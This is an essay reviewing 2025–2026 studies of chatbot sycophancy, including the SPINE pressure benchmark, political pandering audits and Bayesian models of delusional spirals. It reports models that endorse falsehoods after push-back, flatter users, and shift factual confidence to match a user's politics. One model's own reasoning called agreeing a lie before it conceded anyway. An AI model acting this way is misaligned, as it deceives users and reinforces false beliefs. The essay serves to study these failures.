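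Every model gave way to user push-back. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Accounts differ slightly on how many models endorsed false claims. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) says that every model ended up confirming false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. The UN reports that every model gave way but only some endorsed such claims. The difference matters because a chatbot can drop a correct answer and say "the science is debated" without asserting the opposite.

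UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, said in an interview that models reverse their answers in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back. That figure is the share of changed answers that changed at the first objection, and most answers did not change. If accuracy fell by about a third and eight-tenths of that loss came at the first objection, that objection made roughly a quarter of the answers wrong. This is close to the low end of the range for SycEval's models, although the questions and scoring were different.

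Most of the reversals came before the researchers had offered any evidence, which makes them capitulation in the strict sense. A model that changes its answer after seeing fabricated evidence may be gullible rather than sycophantic, because it has received what looks like a reason. The UN's account describes the 15 models as "leading" but doesn't name them, so the result can't be assigned to a particular generation of models.

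The models also made many mistakes when nobody was pressing them. Their accuracy averaged 88.6 percent in English but 78.3 percent in Swahili. Even the strongest models scored only 71 to 77 percent when asked whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8 percent, about the same as guessing. These errors can also mislead people, but they are not evidence of sycophancy.

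### Twenty-five turns of pressure

Both of those studies stopped after a few objections. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M studied what happens when users keep objecting, and presented the work at EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. According to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), they found that enough objections can get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. Tianyu Jiang, one of the Cincinnati researchers, said that models reject a crazy idea the first time but give in after a few more turns. When the university announced the finding in early November 2026, it added that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study.

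*SPINE* (2026), a preprint by Tang, Wei, Jiang and colleagues, including researchers at Texas A&M, used 100 questions that each contain a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. A second language model played a user who was sure of the assumption, was puzzled that anyone would disagree, and could never concede. In each turn it read the chatbot's latest reply and wrote one sentence with a new argument, choosing from 23 fallacies and plain contradiction. The conversation ran for up to 25 turns and stopped early if the chatbot gave in.

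Claude Sonnet 5 scored each reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, down to 0, for collapse. A reply scored 0 only if it asserted the false assumption as a general truth, without conditions. A human annotator agreed with 86 percent of the model's verdicts in a sample from these questions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each commercial model had collapsed by a given turn.

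| Model | Failed to give the correction at turn 1 | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 65 |

The later columns include questions a model failed at the start, but excluding them changes little. Without them, GPT-5.6 Terra collapses on 63 of 98 questions, or 64 percent. Claude's row deserves some caution because Claude was also the judge. The models collapsed less often on a separate set of 100 requests for advice that rested on a stereotype, with rates by turn 25 ranging from 20 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 62 percent for Gemini.

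Some of the models print their reasoning before they answer, so Tang and colleagues could check whether it contained the correct position when a model collapsed. It did in 50 to 89 percent of the collapsed turns they analysed. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and held that position for several turns before collapsing at turn 12. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models that saw the user's opinion first never strongly favoured the right answer.

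*SPINE* measures something close to a worst case, since few people argue about traffic lights for 25 messages, using a new fallacy in each. The collapse rate was substantially lower when Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with a prewritten script. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with weakening, which followed 44.3 percent of the turns that used them. This makes the test somewhat more realistic, because someone who spends an evening arguing with a chatbot probably has a personal stake in the belief and is likely to show it.

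Another study, which repeated the same false statement to seven models within a conversation, found far lower rates of endorsement. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the models affirmed the statement in between 0.08 and 12.3 percent of their responses. Some alternated unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

Repetition is weaker pressure than a stream of new arguments, but the studies also counted different things. Tang and colleagues stopped each conversation the first time the model gave in and counted the whole conversation as lost, so the model had no chance to recover. The study that Hedrih describes counted single responses. Small rates per response add up over a long conversation. If each of 25 replies independently had a 5 percent chance of affirming the falsehood, the chance of at least one affirmation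 would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. At 0.08 percent per reply it would be 2 percent, and at 12.3 percent it would be 96 percent. Real replies aren't independent, because a model that has conceded once may be more likely to do so again, but the calculation shows that the same chatbot could affirm a falsehood in only 12 percent of its responses and still do so at least once in most conversations.

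TWiT presenter Mikah Sargent tested the newer GPT-6 on two facts, that Canberra is Australia's capital and that 51 is not a prime number. He pushed back three times on each, and the model kept its answer every time. This is encouraging but very little evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra kept its position on 75 of *SPINE*'s 100 questions after five turns, so it too would quite likely have kept its answers in two short conversations.

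### Chatbots and political personas

Few people state their political views to a chatbot, but their messages often reveal them. In *AI Pandering* (2026), James Bisbee, Joshua Clinton, Jennifer Larson and Diana Da In Lee of Vanderbilt University tested whether ChatGPT and Grok respond to such clues. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 play the users in January and February 2026.

Each simulated user had one of five political identities, from the populist right through a centrist to the anti-establishment left, and one of three tones (confrontational, curious or sympathetic). The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times so that one odd conversation would not distort the result. The users wrote short messages, like social media posts, about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. They argued for particular positions without stating their ideology. For example,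 the populist-right user argued that regulators and drug companies are financially compromised, and the mainstream liberal argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure.

To check that the personas were recognisable, the researchers asked GPT-4o to identify the speaker from the opening messages. It recognised the topic almost perfectly. It was only moderately accurate on the speaker's exact identity, mainly because it confused the two conservative identities, but it was much better at distinguishing liberals, centrists and conservatives.

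The audit measured how far each chatbot agreed with the user and validated the user's view, and how much confidence it expressed in factual claims. As one measure of agreement, the simulated user ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged that it had persuaded the chatbot and another if it judged the attempt hopeless. The researchers also calculated how similar the texts were.

*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged on the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. The effect appeared early in conversations and was strongest with extreme and confrontational users. In some conversations, the chatbots encouraged real-world action in line with the user's views.

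The 60 to 90 percent figure does not measure how often chatbots endorse falsehoods, because many of the positions are opinions, such as that voter ID is a reasonable safeguard, and some are true, such as the centrist's view that vaccines are broadly safe. Every simulated user was also instructed to debate the chatbot and try to change its position, so the audit tests resistance to argument as well as sensitivity to the user's identity. A model playing an activist may also count a polite concession as a change in the chatbot's position.

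The result on confidence is harder to dismiss. If a chatbot sounds surer of the same claim with one user than with another, at most one of those levels of confidence can match the evidence. As with ELEPHANT's paired stories, the comparison does not require deciding which user is right. It shows that the chatbots' account of the facts changed with the user, but not how often they presented a false claim as true.

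### Two weeks of real conversations

Bisbee and colleagues also looked for partisan framing in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where it is often unclear who the users are and what the chatbot could know about them. Researchers at Penn State and MIT avoided both problems by recruiting 38 participants, who used a chatbot in daily life for two weeks. The researchers then examined how five language models behaved with and without the context built up over that time.

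User context made four of the five models more agreeable when responding to requests for personal advice, according to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*. The largest increase came when a model had a short profile of the user in its memory. For political topics, participants compared explanations that a model wrote with and without their context, and rated how closely each reflected their own perspective. The explanations reflected a participant's perspective more closely when the model could accurately infer that person's views.

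This is the most realistic evidence on memory, because the histories came from people who were not trying to win an argument. It bears on premise 1 only indirectly, because the advice results concern approval of users more than facts, and an explanation can reflect someone's perspective without saying anything false. The sample is small, and the preprint dates from September 2025, so its models are more than a year old. But people may switch on a stored profile for convenience and forget about it, and most laboratory tests miss any effect it has because they start with an empty conversation.

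### Chatbots that hold their ground

In some tests, chatbots have resisted false claims much more. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, found in 2026 that chatbots kept disputing election conspiracy theories even after repeated objections. This seems to contradict the climate study and the study by Bisbee and colleagues, which also covered elections.

The wording of the claims may explain part of the difference. An election conspiracy theory is usually a specific claim that officials, courts and reporters have examined at length, so a model's training text contains many explicit rebuttals. Bisbee and colleagues' populist-right user made the vaguer argument that the electoral system is vulnerable to manipulation and lacks transparency. A chatbot can agree with much of that without accepting that anyone stole an election. Developers may also have given election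 claims special attention because mistakes about them attract so much publicity, but that would not explain why models gave in on the cause of climate change, which is also a prominent topic.

Chatbots appeared to do the opposite of pandering in an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, he had chatbots discuss 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, with simulated users. Half of the users had no political background, and half had personas modelled on real Americans' beliefs. On average, the conversations drew committed partisans on both sides away from extreme beliefs, even when the chatbots had information about a user's leanings. Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left by similar amounts.

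A chatbot can pander to users' politics and still give them answers more moderate than their own views. Suppose political views run from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, and a chatbot gives answers at 4 to a user at 9 and answers at −5 to a user at −9. Its answers to the two users differ by nine points, so an audit that compares users will show that it adapts to their politics. Yet each user hears something closer to the centre than their own view, so an analysis of where the conversation leads will show moderation. Bisbee and colleagues asked how answers differ between users, and Burn-Murdoch asked where conversations lead.

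Moderate answers are also not necessarily accurate. Many of the survey's questions concern policy preferences, which have no correct answer. On a factual matter, such as whether a vaccine causes a particular disease, a chatbot that takes a position between a user's false belief and the truth still misleads them. Burn-Murdoch's analysis is good evidence against the idea that chatbots generally make partisans more extreme, but it does not show how often they endorse false claims.

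### What changes the rate

How a study scores tone affects its result as much as the topic does. The judge in *SPINE* scored partial concessions, but the collapse rate counts only outright assertions of the falsehood. Bisbee and colleagues counted validation as one part of pandering. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that giving a model information about the user made it more emotionally aligned with them, while the effect on its independence of judgement depended on the role it was playing. A memory feature might therefore raise a chatbot's score on a test of warmth without changing its factual accuracy.

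Tests of sycophancy agree poorly with one another. *PARROT* (2025) describes Syco-bench, a benchmark that separately tests whether a model takes the user's side, mirrors their views, judges an idea by whose it is, and accepts delusional claims. The correlations between these tests were below 0.3, so a model's score on one accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in its score on another. A chatbot's general reputation for flattery is therefore not enough to tell how often it endorses false claims.

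The figures so far don't show a clear decline in sycophancy among newer models, although companies have worked to reduce it. In *SycEval*, the 2024 models changed at least a quarter of their correct answers to wrong ones after objections. In *SPINE*, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most resistant commercial model, but it still gave in on a quarter of the questions within five turns. The tests are too different to establish a trend. Models released at about the same time also vary a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in twice as often as GPT-5.6 Terra over those five turns.

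Premise 1 is well supported for users who argue. On many factual topics, a user who objects to a correct answer has a substantial chance of getting a worse one, and the chance rises if the user persists. The premise has weaker support for well-known conspiracy theories. It is unproven for ordinary conversations, because these studies measure how chatbots respond once a user defends a false belief, not how often users do so.

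The missing number could considerably change the estimate of how often chatbots endorse false claims. For example, if a user defends something false in one conversation in 50, and the chatbot gives way in a quarter of those, it would endorse a falsehood in one conversation in 200. Most people wouldn't call that often, but in a service with 500 million weekly users, each having one conversation a week, it would mean 2.5 million endorsements every week.

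## How agreement can strengthen a false belief

A chatbot's agreement changes what a user believes only if she gives it some weight. According to premise 2, she does, and becomes more confident as a result. This seems odd, because a chatbot can tell someone she is right to worry about vaccines without telling her anything about vaccines. In February 2026, two groups of researchers published mathematical accounts of how agreement can still raise a person's confidence, even if she reasons carefully and doesn't want to be flattered. In both accounts, she goes wrong because she misjudges how the chatbot chose its evidence.

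### Updating on evidence

Both accounts use Bayesian updating, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to follow with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who is 50 percent sure of a claim gives it odds of 1, and someone who is 75 percent sure gives it odds of 3. When new evidence arrives, a person multiplies their odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

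Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her neighbours are watching her. She expects their curtain to move on three days in five if they are watching, and on two days in five if they aren't. Movement is therefore 1.5 times as likely if they are watching, so seeing the curtain move one day raises her odds from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60 percent. A second movement raises the odds to 2.25, or 69 percent.

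The rule gives good results only if she is right about how the evidence reached her. Suppose a friend watches the window and tells her only about the days when the curtain moved. Each report is true, but she doesn't hear about the days when the curtain stayed still. If she doesn't know the friend is leaving those days out, she will become far too suspicious even though her arithmetic is correct.

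### A conversation in rounds

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who talks to a chatbot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. She starts undecided, giving each answer a 50 percent chance of being true. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. The model draws it at random in line with her current belief, so if she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70 percent of rounds.
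2. The chatbot privately collects some items of evidence, two in the simulations. Each has a 60 percent chance of supporting the true view and a 40 percent chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one item to the user.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and a new round begins.

The chatbot follows one of two rules in step 3. Under the impartial rule, it picks one of its items at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic rule, it reports whatever would most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, and invents an item if neither of the real ones would increase it. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply follows the sycophantic rule. This rule doesn't favour either answer, so a user who voices the true view gets support for it.

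A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user grows steadily more confident of a false belief. Chandra and colleagues call it catastrophic if she becomes at least 99 percent sure within 100 rounds. A person that confident might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination. Their first simulated user is naive, meaning she assumes every reply is impartial.

### Twelve validating replies

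For the naive user, each reply that supports the false view multiplies its odds by 1.5, and each reply against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, she needs only 12 more replies for the false view than against it to become at least 99 percent sure, which means odds of 99 to 1. Eleven bring the odds to about 86 to 1, and the twelfth brings them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2 percent.

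An impartial chatbot rarely produces such a surplus, because only 40 percent of its replies support the false view. On average, the user receives one more item supporting the truth than the false view every five rounds. The chance that items supporting the false view ever lead by 12 is (0.4/0.6)¹², or just under 0.8 percent. This is why even the impartial chatbot caused a few catastrophic spirals in the simulations.

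A sycophantic chatbot's replies depend on the user's belief, and her belief depends on the replies. If a few items happen to favour the false view, she becomes more likely to voice it, and the chatbot then gives it more support. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Even at a rate of 0.1, the naive user had significantly more catastrophic spirals than with the impartial chatbot, and the number kept rising with the rate. At a rate of 1, half of the conversations ended in a catastrophic spiral, because the user received no information about the world and was as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

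The invented items cause some of this harm by themselves. To separate their effect from that of agreement, Chandra and colleagues simulated another chatbot that invented items just as often but chose them at random, whatever the user had said. This chatbot also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every rate above 0. Random inventions can mislead the user, but they don't become more misleading as she becomes more convinced.

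It is hard to say where real chatbots fall on this curve. Chandra and colleagues use a rough estimate of 50 to 70 percent, taken from SycEval. But SycEval counts changed answers, which is quite different from measuring the share of all replies that a chatbot selects to please the user. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### A chatbot that only tells the truth

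An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. Chandra and colleagues tested a version that could report only facts but still chose the one that best supported the user's view. It resembles a chatbot that searches the web and cites real sources but has been trained to win users' approval.

If the user voices the false view, the truthful chatbot can support her unless both of its items favour the truth, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It can therefore support her in 64 percent of rounds, against 40 percent for an impartial chatbot. A user who keeps voicing the false view sees, on average, 0.28 more items per round for it than against it. She passes 99 percent confidence in it after about 43 rounds, although every item she has read is genuine. With an impartial chatbot, she would have moved towards the truth.

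The simulated user doesn't always voice the same view, though, which protects her at first. When she voices the true view, the chatbot supports the false one only if both items do, which happens in 16 percent of rounds. While she is undecided, she voices each view half the time, so she hears support for the falsehood in 40 percent of rounds, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once she is more than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood, the average reply makes her surer. An undecided user passes that point after hearing three more items for the falsehood than against it. In a conversation of unlimited length, she has about a 15 percent chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of the falsehood, roughly 20 times the chance with an impartial chatbot.

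These figures are for a chatbot that always follows the sycophantic rule. If it does so in fewer than about 42 percent of replies, there is no tipping point, and even a nearly convinced user drifts back towards the truth on average. But she does so more slowly than with an impartial chatbot, so a chance run of misleading evidence can move her further from the truth. In the simulations, the truthful chatbot caused far fewer spirals than the one that invented evidence, but still significantly more than the impartial one, even when only 10 percent of its replies were sycophantic.

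Selected facts can also strengthen real people's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for it. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points.

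Much of that reduction came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to set out the facts. In the remaining conversations, the supposedly truthful model kept 64 percent of its original effect. Nearly 6 percent of its checkable claims were still false, so this was not a perfect test of whether true claims alone can mislead, but belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call the technique paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The experiment shows that selected facts can mislead people, but because the model was instructed to persuade, it doesn't show how often an agreeable chatbot selects such facts unprompted.

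### A user who knows about sycophancy

The other remedy Chandra and colleagues tested was a warning. Their informed user knows both reply rules but not how often the chatbot follows each. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then revises both her estimate of the rate and her belief about the claim after each reply.

This makes her discount agreement. Suppose she has settled on a sycophancy rate of 50 percent and voices the false view to a chatbot that invents evidence. If that view were right, the chatbot would agree 80 percent of the time, because half of its replies agree automatically and 60 percent of the impartial half also agree. If the view were wrong, it would agree 70 percent of the time. Each agreeing reply therefore multiplies her odds by 8/7, or about 1.14, compared with 1.5 for the naive user. She would need 35 agreeing replies and no contradictions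 to go from undecided to 99 percent confident. Only the impartial rule can produce a contradiction, so she gives contradictions full weight, and each one cancels about three agreements.

Catastrophic spirals were much rarer among informed users. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, notes that the charts for informed users only go up to 1.5 percent, compared with 60 percent for naive users. The low rate is partly a mathematical necessity. A user who understands how the chatbot works is right 99 times in 100 when she is 99 percent sure of something. If she starts undecided, she can therefore become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible.

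Spirals were still infrequent, but they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5. They became less common from 0.6 upwards. An informed user detects sycophancy by noticing that the replies follow her opinions, which is much easier when they follow them closely.

Suppose she voices each view ten times in 20 rounds. An impartial chatbot would agree with her about ten times. A chatbot that invented support in every round would agree all 20 times, and an impartial one would do that in fewer than one in a million such conversations, so she would soon stop giving its replies any weight. But a chatbot with a sycophancy rate of 30 percent would agree about 13 times, and an impartial one would agree at least that often in roughly one conversation in eight. She can't tell this chatbot from an impartial one that happened to agree with her often,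 so she continues to learn from it, and some of what she learns is false. Heavy sycophancy also harms her, because once she discounts everything the chatbot tells her, her belief stays near 50 percent and she never finds out whether vaccines are safe.

When both safeguards were combined, an informed user with a truthful chatbot had fewer spirals than a naive user at every sycophancy rate, but the number still rose with the rate and was significantly above the impartial level from 0.2 upwards. The truthful chatbot also misled informed users more often than chatbots that invented facts did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when a chatbot only selects facts, and a simple calculation is consistent with this. Over the same 20 rounds, a truthful chatbot that always followed the sycophantic rule would agree only about 15 times, because sometimes neither item would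 suit the user. An inventing chatbot would agree that often at a sycophancy rate of just under 50 percent, so a truthful chatbot that is always sycophantic can appear only moderately sycophantic.

Chandra and colleagues compare this with a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. The comparison is apt, but the phrase "Even in Ideal Bayesians" in their title suggests more than the simulations found. All the large effects occur in the naive user, who calculates perfectly but is wrong about her source. The informed user is closer to an ideal reasoner, and she is rarely deluded. Chandra and colleagues argue that small probabilities matter when a billion people use chatbots, which is true, but few of those people spend 100 rounds on one question.

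### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the second account, in which the chatbot provides examples that would be typical if the user's guess were right, without needing to pick the most flattering one. For example, someone who thinks films are getting longer might ask about it and receive a list of recent long films.

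The user begins with some initial evidence d₀, which gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks a hypothesis h* according to those probabilities and tells the chatbot. An unbiased source would ignore h* and draw its next example from the world. Over many examples, her belief would then settle on the hypothesis that best fits the world. The sycophantic chatbot draws its example d₁ from p(d | h*), the examples she would expect if h* were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates in the usual way:

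p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and gives the probability she assigned to seeing d₁. Her average belief after the reply is the whole expression multiplied by the actual probability of d₁, summed over all possible examples. Since the chatbot draws d₁ from whichever hypothesis she voiced, that actual probability is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), which equals the denominator and cancels it. This leaves the sum of p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) over all examples. Because the probabilities of the examples under h add up to 1, this sum is p(h | d₀), so her average belief after the reply is the same as her belief before it.

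In the vaccine model, an undecided user voices each view half the time, and the chatbot then produces an item supporting that view with probability 0.6. She is equally likely to receive an item for the false view, which raises her belief in it to 60 percent, or an item against it, which lowers her belief to 40 percent, so her average belief stays at 50 percent. An unbiased source would support the false view only 40 percent of the time, so her average belief in it would fall to 48 percent, a small move towards the truth that the sycophantic chatbot prevents.

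Users can all become nearly certain even if their average belief doesn't change. If a user sticks with her first guess, all later examples come from that guess, and her confidence in it approaches certainty. Even if she picks a new hypothesis each round, her belief keeps moving until it nears 0 or 100 percent, where new examples barely affect it. Of 100 users who begin undecided between a truth and a falsehood, about 50 would end up sure of each, and all 100 would feel that they had checked.

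### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction on people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule. In Wason's version, any increasing sequence fitted the rule, but players tended to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and to test it with sequences that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12. These also fitted the true rule, so the wrong guess seemed confirmed.

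In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. The 557 participants played three rounds with a chatbot running GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the rest. Participants were in five groups, and the chatbot had different instructions for each. The table gives the results for four of the groups, including the change in confidence, in points, from the first round to the third.

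| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on sequences (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth group's chatbot was told to praise participants and make them feel clever, but not which sequences to use. In this group, 11.8 percent found the rule, twice the share in the default group. Each group had only about 100 people, so the difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that a flattering tone made people less likely to find the rule. In the theory, the choice of examples strengthens the false belief, and a chatbot can choose those examples while keeping a neutral tone.

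The confidence results support the theory well. Participants became surer when the sequences fitted their guess and less sure when the sequences contradicted it, a difference of 30 points. The gap was nearly as large among those who never found the rule. The default chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points, but the increase was significant, and about 94 percent of that group were wrong at the end. Confidence fell steeply among people who saw random sequences, which is a healthy response because most of them had good reason to doubt their guess.

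The results on discovery are less certain. Batista and Griffiths had planned to show that fewer people find the rule with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones. The rates were 8.4 and 14.1 percent, but the difference was not significant. People using the default chatbot found the rule significantly less often than those using the disconfirming one, but only on a one-sided test that narrowly passed the usual threshold (p = 0.043). The most striking contrast, 29.5 percent against 5.9 percent, was not among the planned comparisons. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it should be replicated.

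Two other planned comparisons, between the default chatbot and the confirming one, also found no significant difference. This fits the prediction that the two would be similar, but is only weak evidence for it. Batista and Griffiths therefore ran an extra test, which found the groups' discovery rates equivalent to within 11.9 percentage points. That margin is too wide to establish much, because the rates themselves were only 5.9 and 8.4 percent.

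The random-sequence group also had a higher dropout rate. About 16 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of the group that saw confirming sequences, perhaps because being wrong repeatedly is discouraging. If everyone who dropped out had failed to find the rule, the random group's success rate would still have been around 25 percent, so the uneven dropout can't explain the contrast with the default chatbot.

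Surprisingly, random sequences helped participants more than sequences chosen to prove them wrong, perhaps because a disconfirming sequence can suggest another wrong rule. Batista and Griffiths give the example of 2-8-14, which rules out "going up by two" but suggests "going up by six". A random sequence such as 40-6-18 would suggest little except that the numbers are even. If so, a chatbot that merely contradicts people may not help them much, and they would do better with a fair sample of the evidence.

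### How well the assumptions hold

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes Chandra and colleagues' work as a formal proof, but the figures come from simulations. These simulations reduce complicated beliefs to a question with two answers, a limitation noted in the article.

Limiting the user to two possible answers matters less than where the user starts, because Batista and Griffiths' derivation works for any number of hypotheses and reaches a similar conclusion. The simulated user starts at 50 percent, but most people are far from undecided about whether the Earth is flat. Someone who gives a falsehood a 1 percent chance needs 23 net validating items to reach 99 percent, compared with 12 for someone who starts at 50 percent. She also voices the false view in only one round in a hundred, so a sycophantic chatbot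 nearly always confirms the truth. In these models, sycophancy strengthens whichever view the user already leans towards. It is most dangerous for people who are unsure or already half convinced, and it makes well-informed people surer of things that are true.

The naive user also treats each reply as new evidence. A real chatbot may repeat one argument in twelve different wordings, which a careful listener would count only once. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many participants in their experiments treated overlapping information as independent, although individuals differed greatly. Some users probably resemble the naive one closely and others hardly at all, so an average effect may hide a small group at much higher risk.

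Neither model includes outside sources such as newspapers or friends. If the user in the vaccine model also sees one impartial item from elsewhere after each reply from the truthful but always sycophantic chatbot, the tipping point rises from 71 percent confidence in the falsehood to about 92 percent. An undecided user is much less likely to reach that level by bad luck. Two impartial items per round remove the tipping point. With only one, a user who is already 95 percent sure of the falsehood would still drift further toward it. Outside information therefore protects people better before they are convinced than afterwards, when they may also have cut back on it.

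*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) reaches a similar result with different mathematics. It measures belief by the logarithm of the odds, which changes continuously. In the simplest version, a user is pulled back towards being undecided with a strength set by r, while the chatbot's agreement, combined with her liking for flattery, pushes her away with strength a. If a is less than 2r, she returns to 50 percent. If a is greater than 2r, being undecided is unstable, and she settles into a firm belief on one side or the other.

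With r = 0.5 and a = 2, for example, she settles at about 90 percent sure of the falsehood. Genuine evidence adds a steady push towards the truth. If that push is stronger than about 0.9 in the model's units, her belief can no longer settle on the falsehood and moves back to the objective side. Weaker evidence only makes her a little less sure. But in this model, the chatbot retrieves the evidence from the web and passes it to her. If it selects facts that fit her belief, their push adds to a instead of opposing it. Ghosh and colleagues chose their values for illustration, so the thresholds show how such a system could behave and don't measure anyone's susceptibility.

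It is also uncertain whether real people, like the informed user, learn how reliable a chatbot is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned quickly, following the reliable chatbot 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48 percent of the time, and the one that was always right was no more persuasive, at 38 percent.

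This result suggests that people are not very vigilant, but it doesn't directly refute the simulations of informed users. Jones and colleagues assigned the chatbot's position in advance, so its replies didn't follow participants' opinions, which would have been the main clue to sycophancy. Five short conversations are also far fewer than the simulations' 100 rounds. The experiment does suggest that people learn to distrust a bad source mainly by finding out that it was wrong, but nobody supplies the correct answer for many of the beliefs discussed here, such as a suspicion about the neighbours. Chandra and colleagues also mention two men who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy during real delusional spirals but carried on.

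In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of whom felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and the researchers estimated how strongly earlier messages from each side predicted later ones. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users. This result is consistent with a feedback loop, but the timing of messages can't prove that one caused another, and people who donate their logs to a study of harm are not typical users.

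Mehta and colleagues also found that the best predictor of a chatbot endorsing a delusion was whether it had already done so, an effect that neither Bayesian account includes. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages influenced its replies more than four times as much as the user's messages did. The simulated chatbots have no memory, so as soon as the user voices a doubt, a sycophantic reply supports it, giving her a way back towards the truth. A chatbot that repeats its earlier position would answer her doubt with more of the delusion, so the simulations may underestimate how hard it is to leave a spiral.

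## What sycophantic chatbots do to the people who use them

In two large sets of experiments, people who talked briefly with an agreeable chatbot were afterwards more sure of themselves than people whose chatbot disagreed. This is roughly what premise 2 predicts. But the researchers had instructed the agreeable chatbots to agree. When the UK AI Security Institute gave a chatbot a similar instruction, people who used it to research political issues learned about as much as people who used an ordinary one.

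### Political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, whose designs Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot was instructed to affirm the participant's view of gun control, and another's was instructed to question it. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group chatted with it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after.

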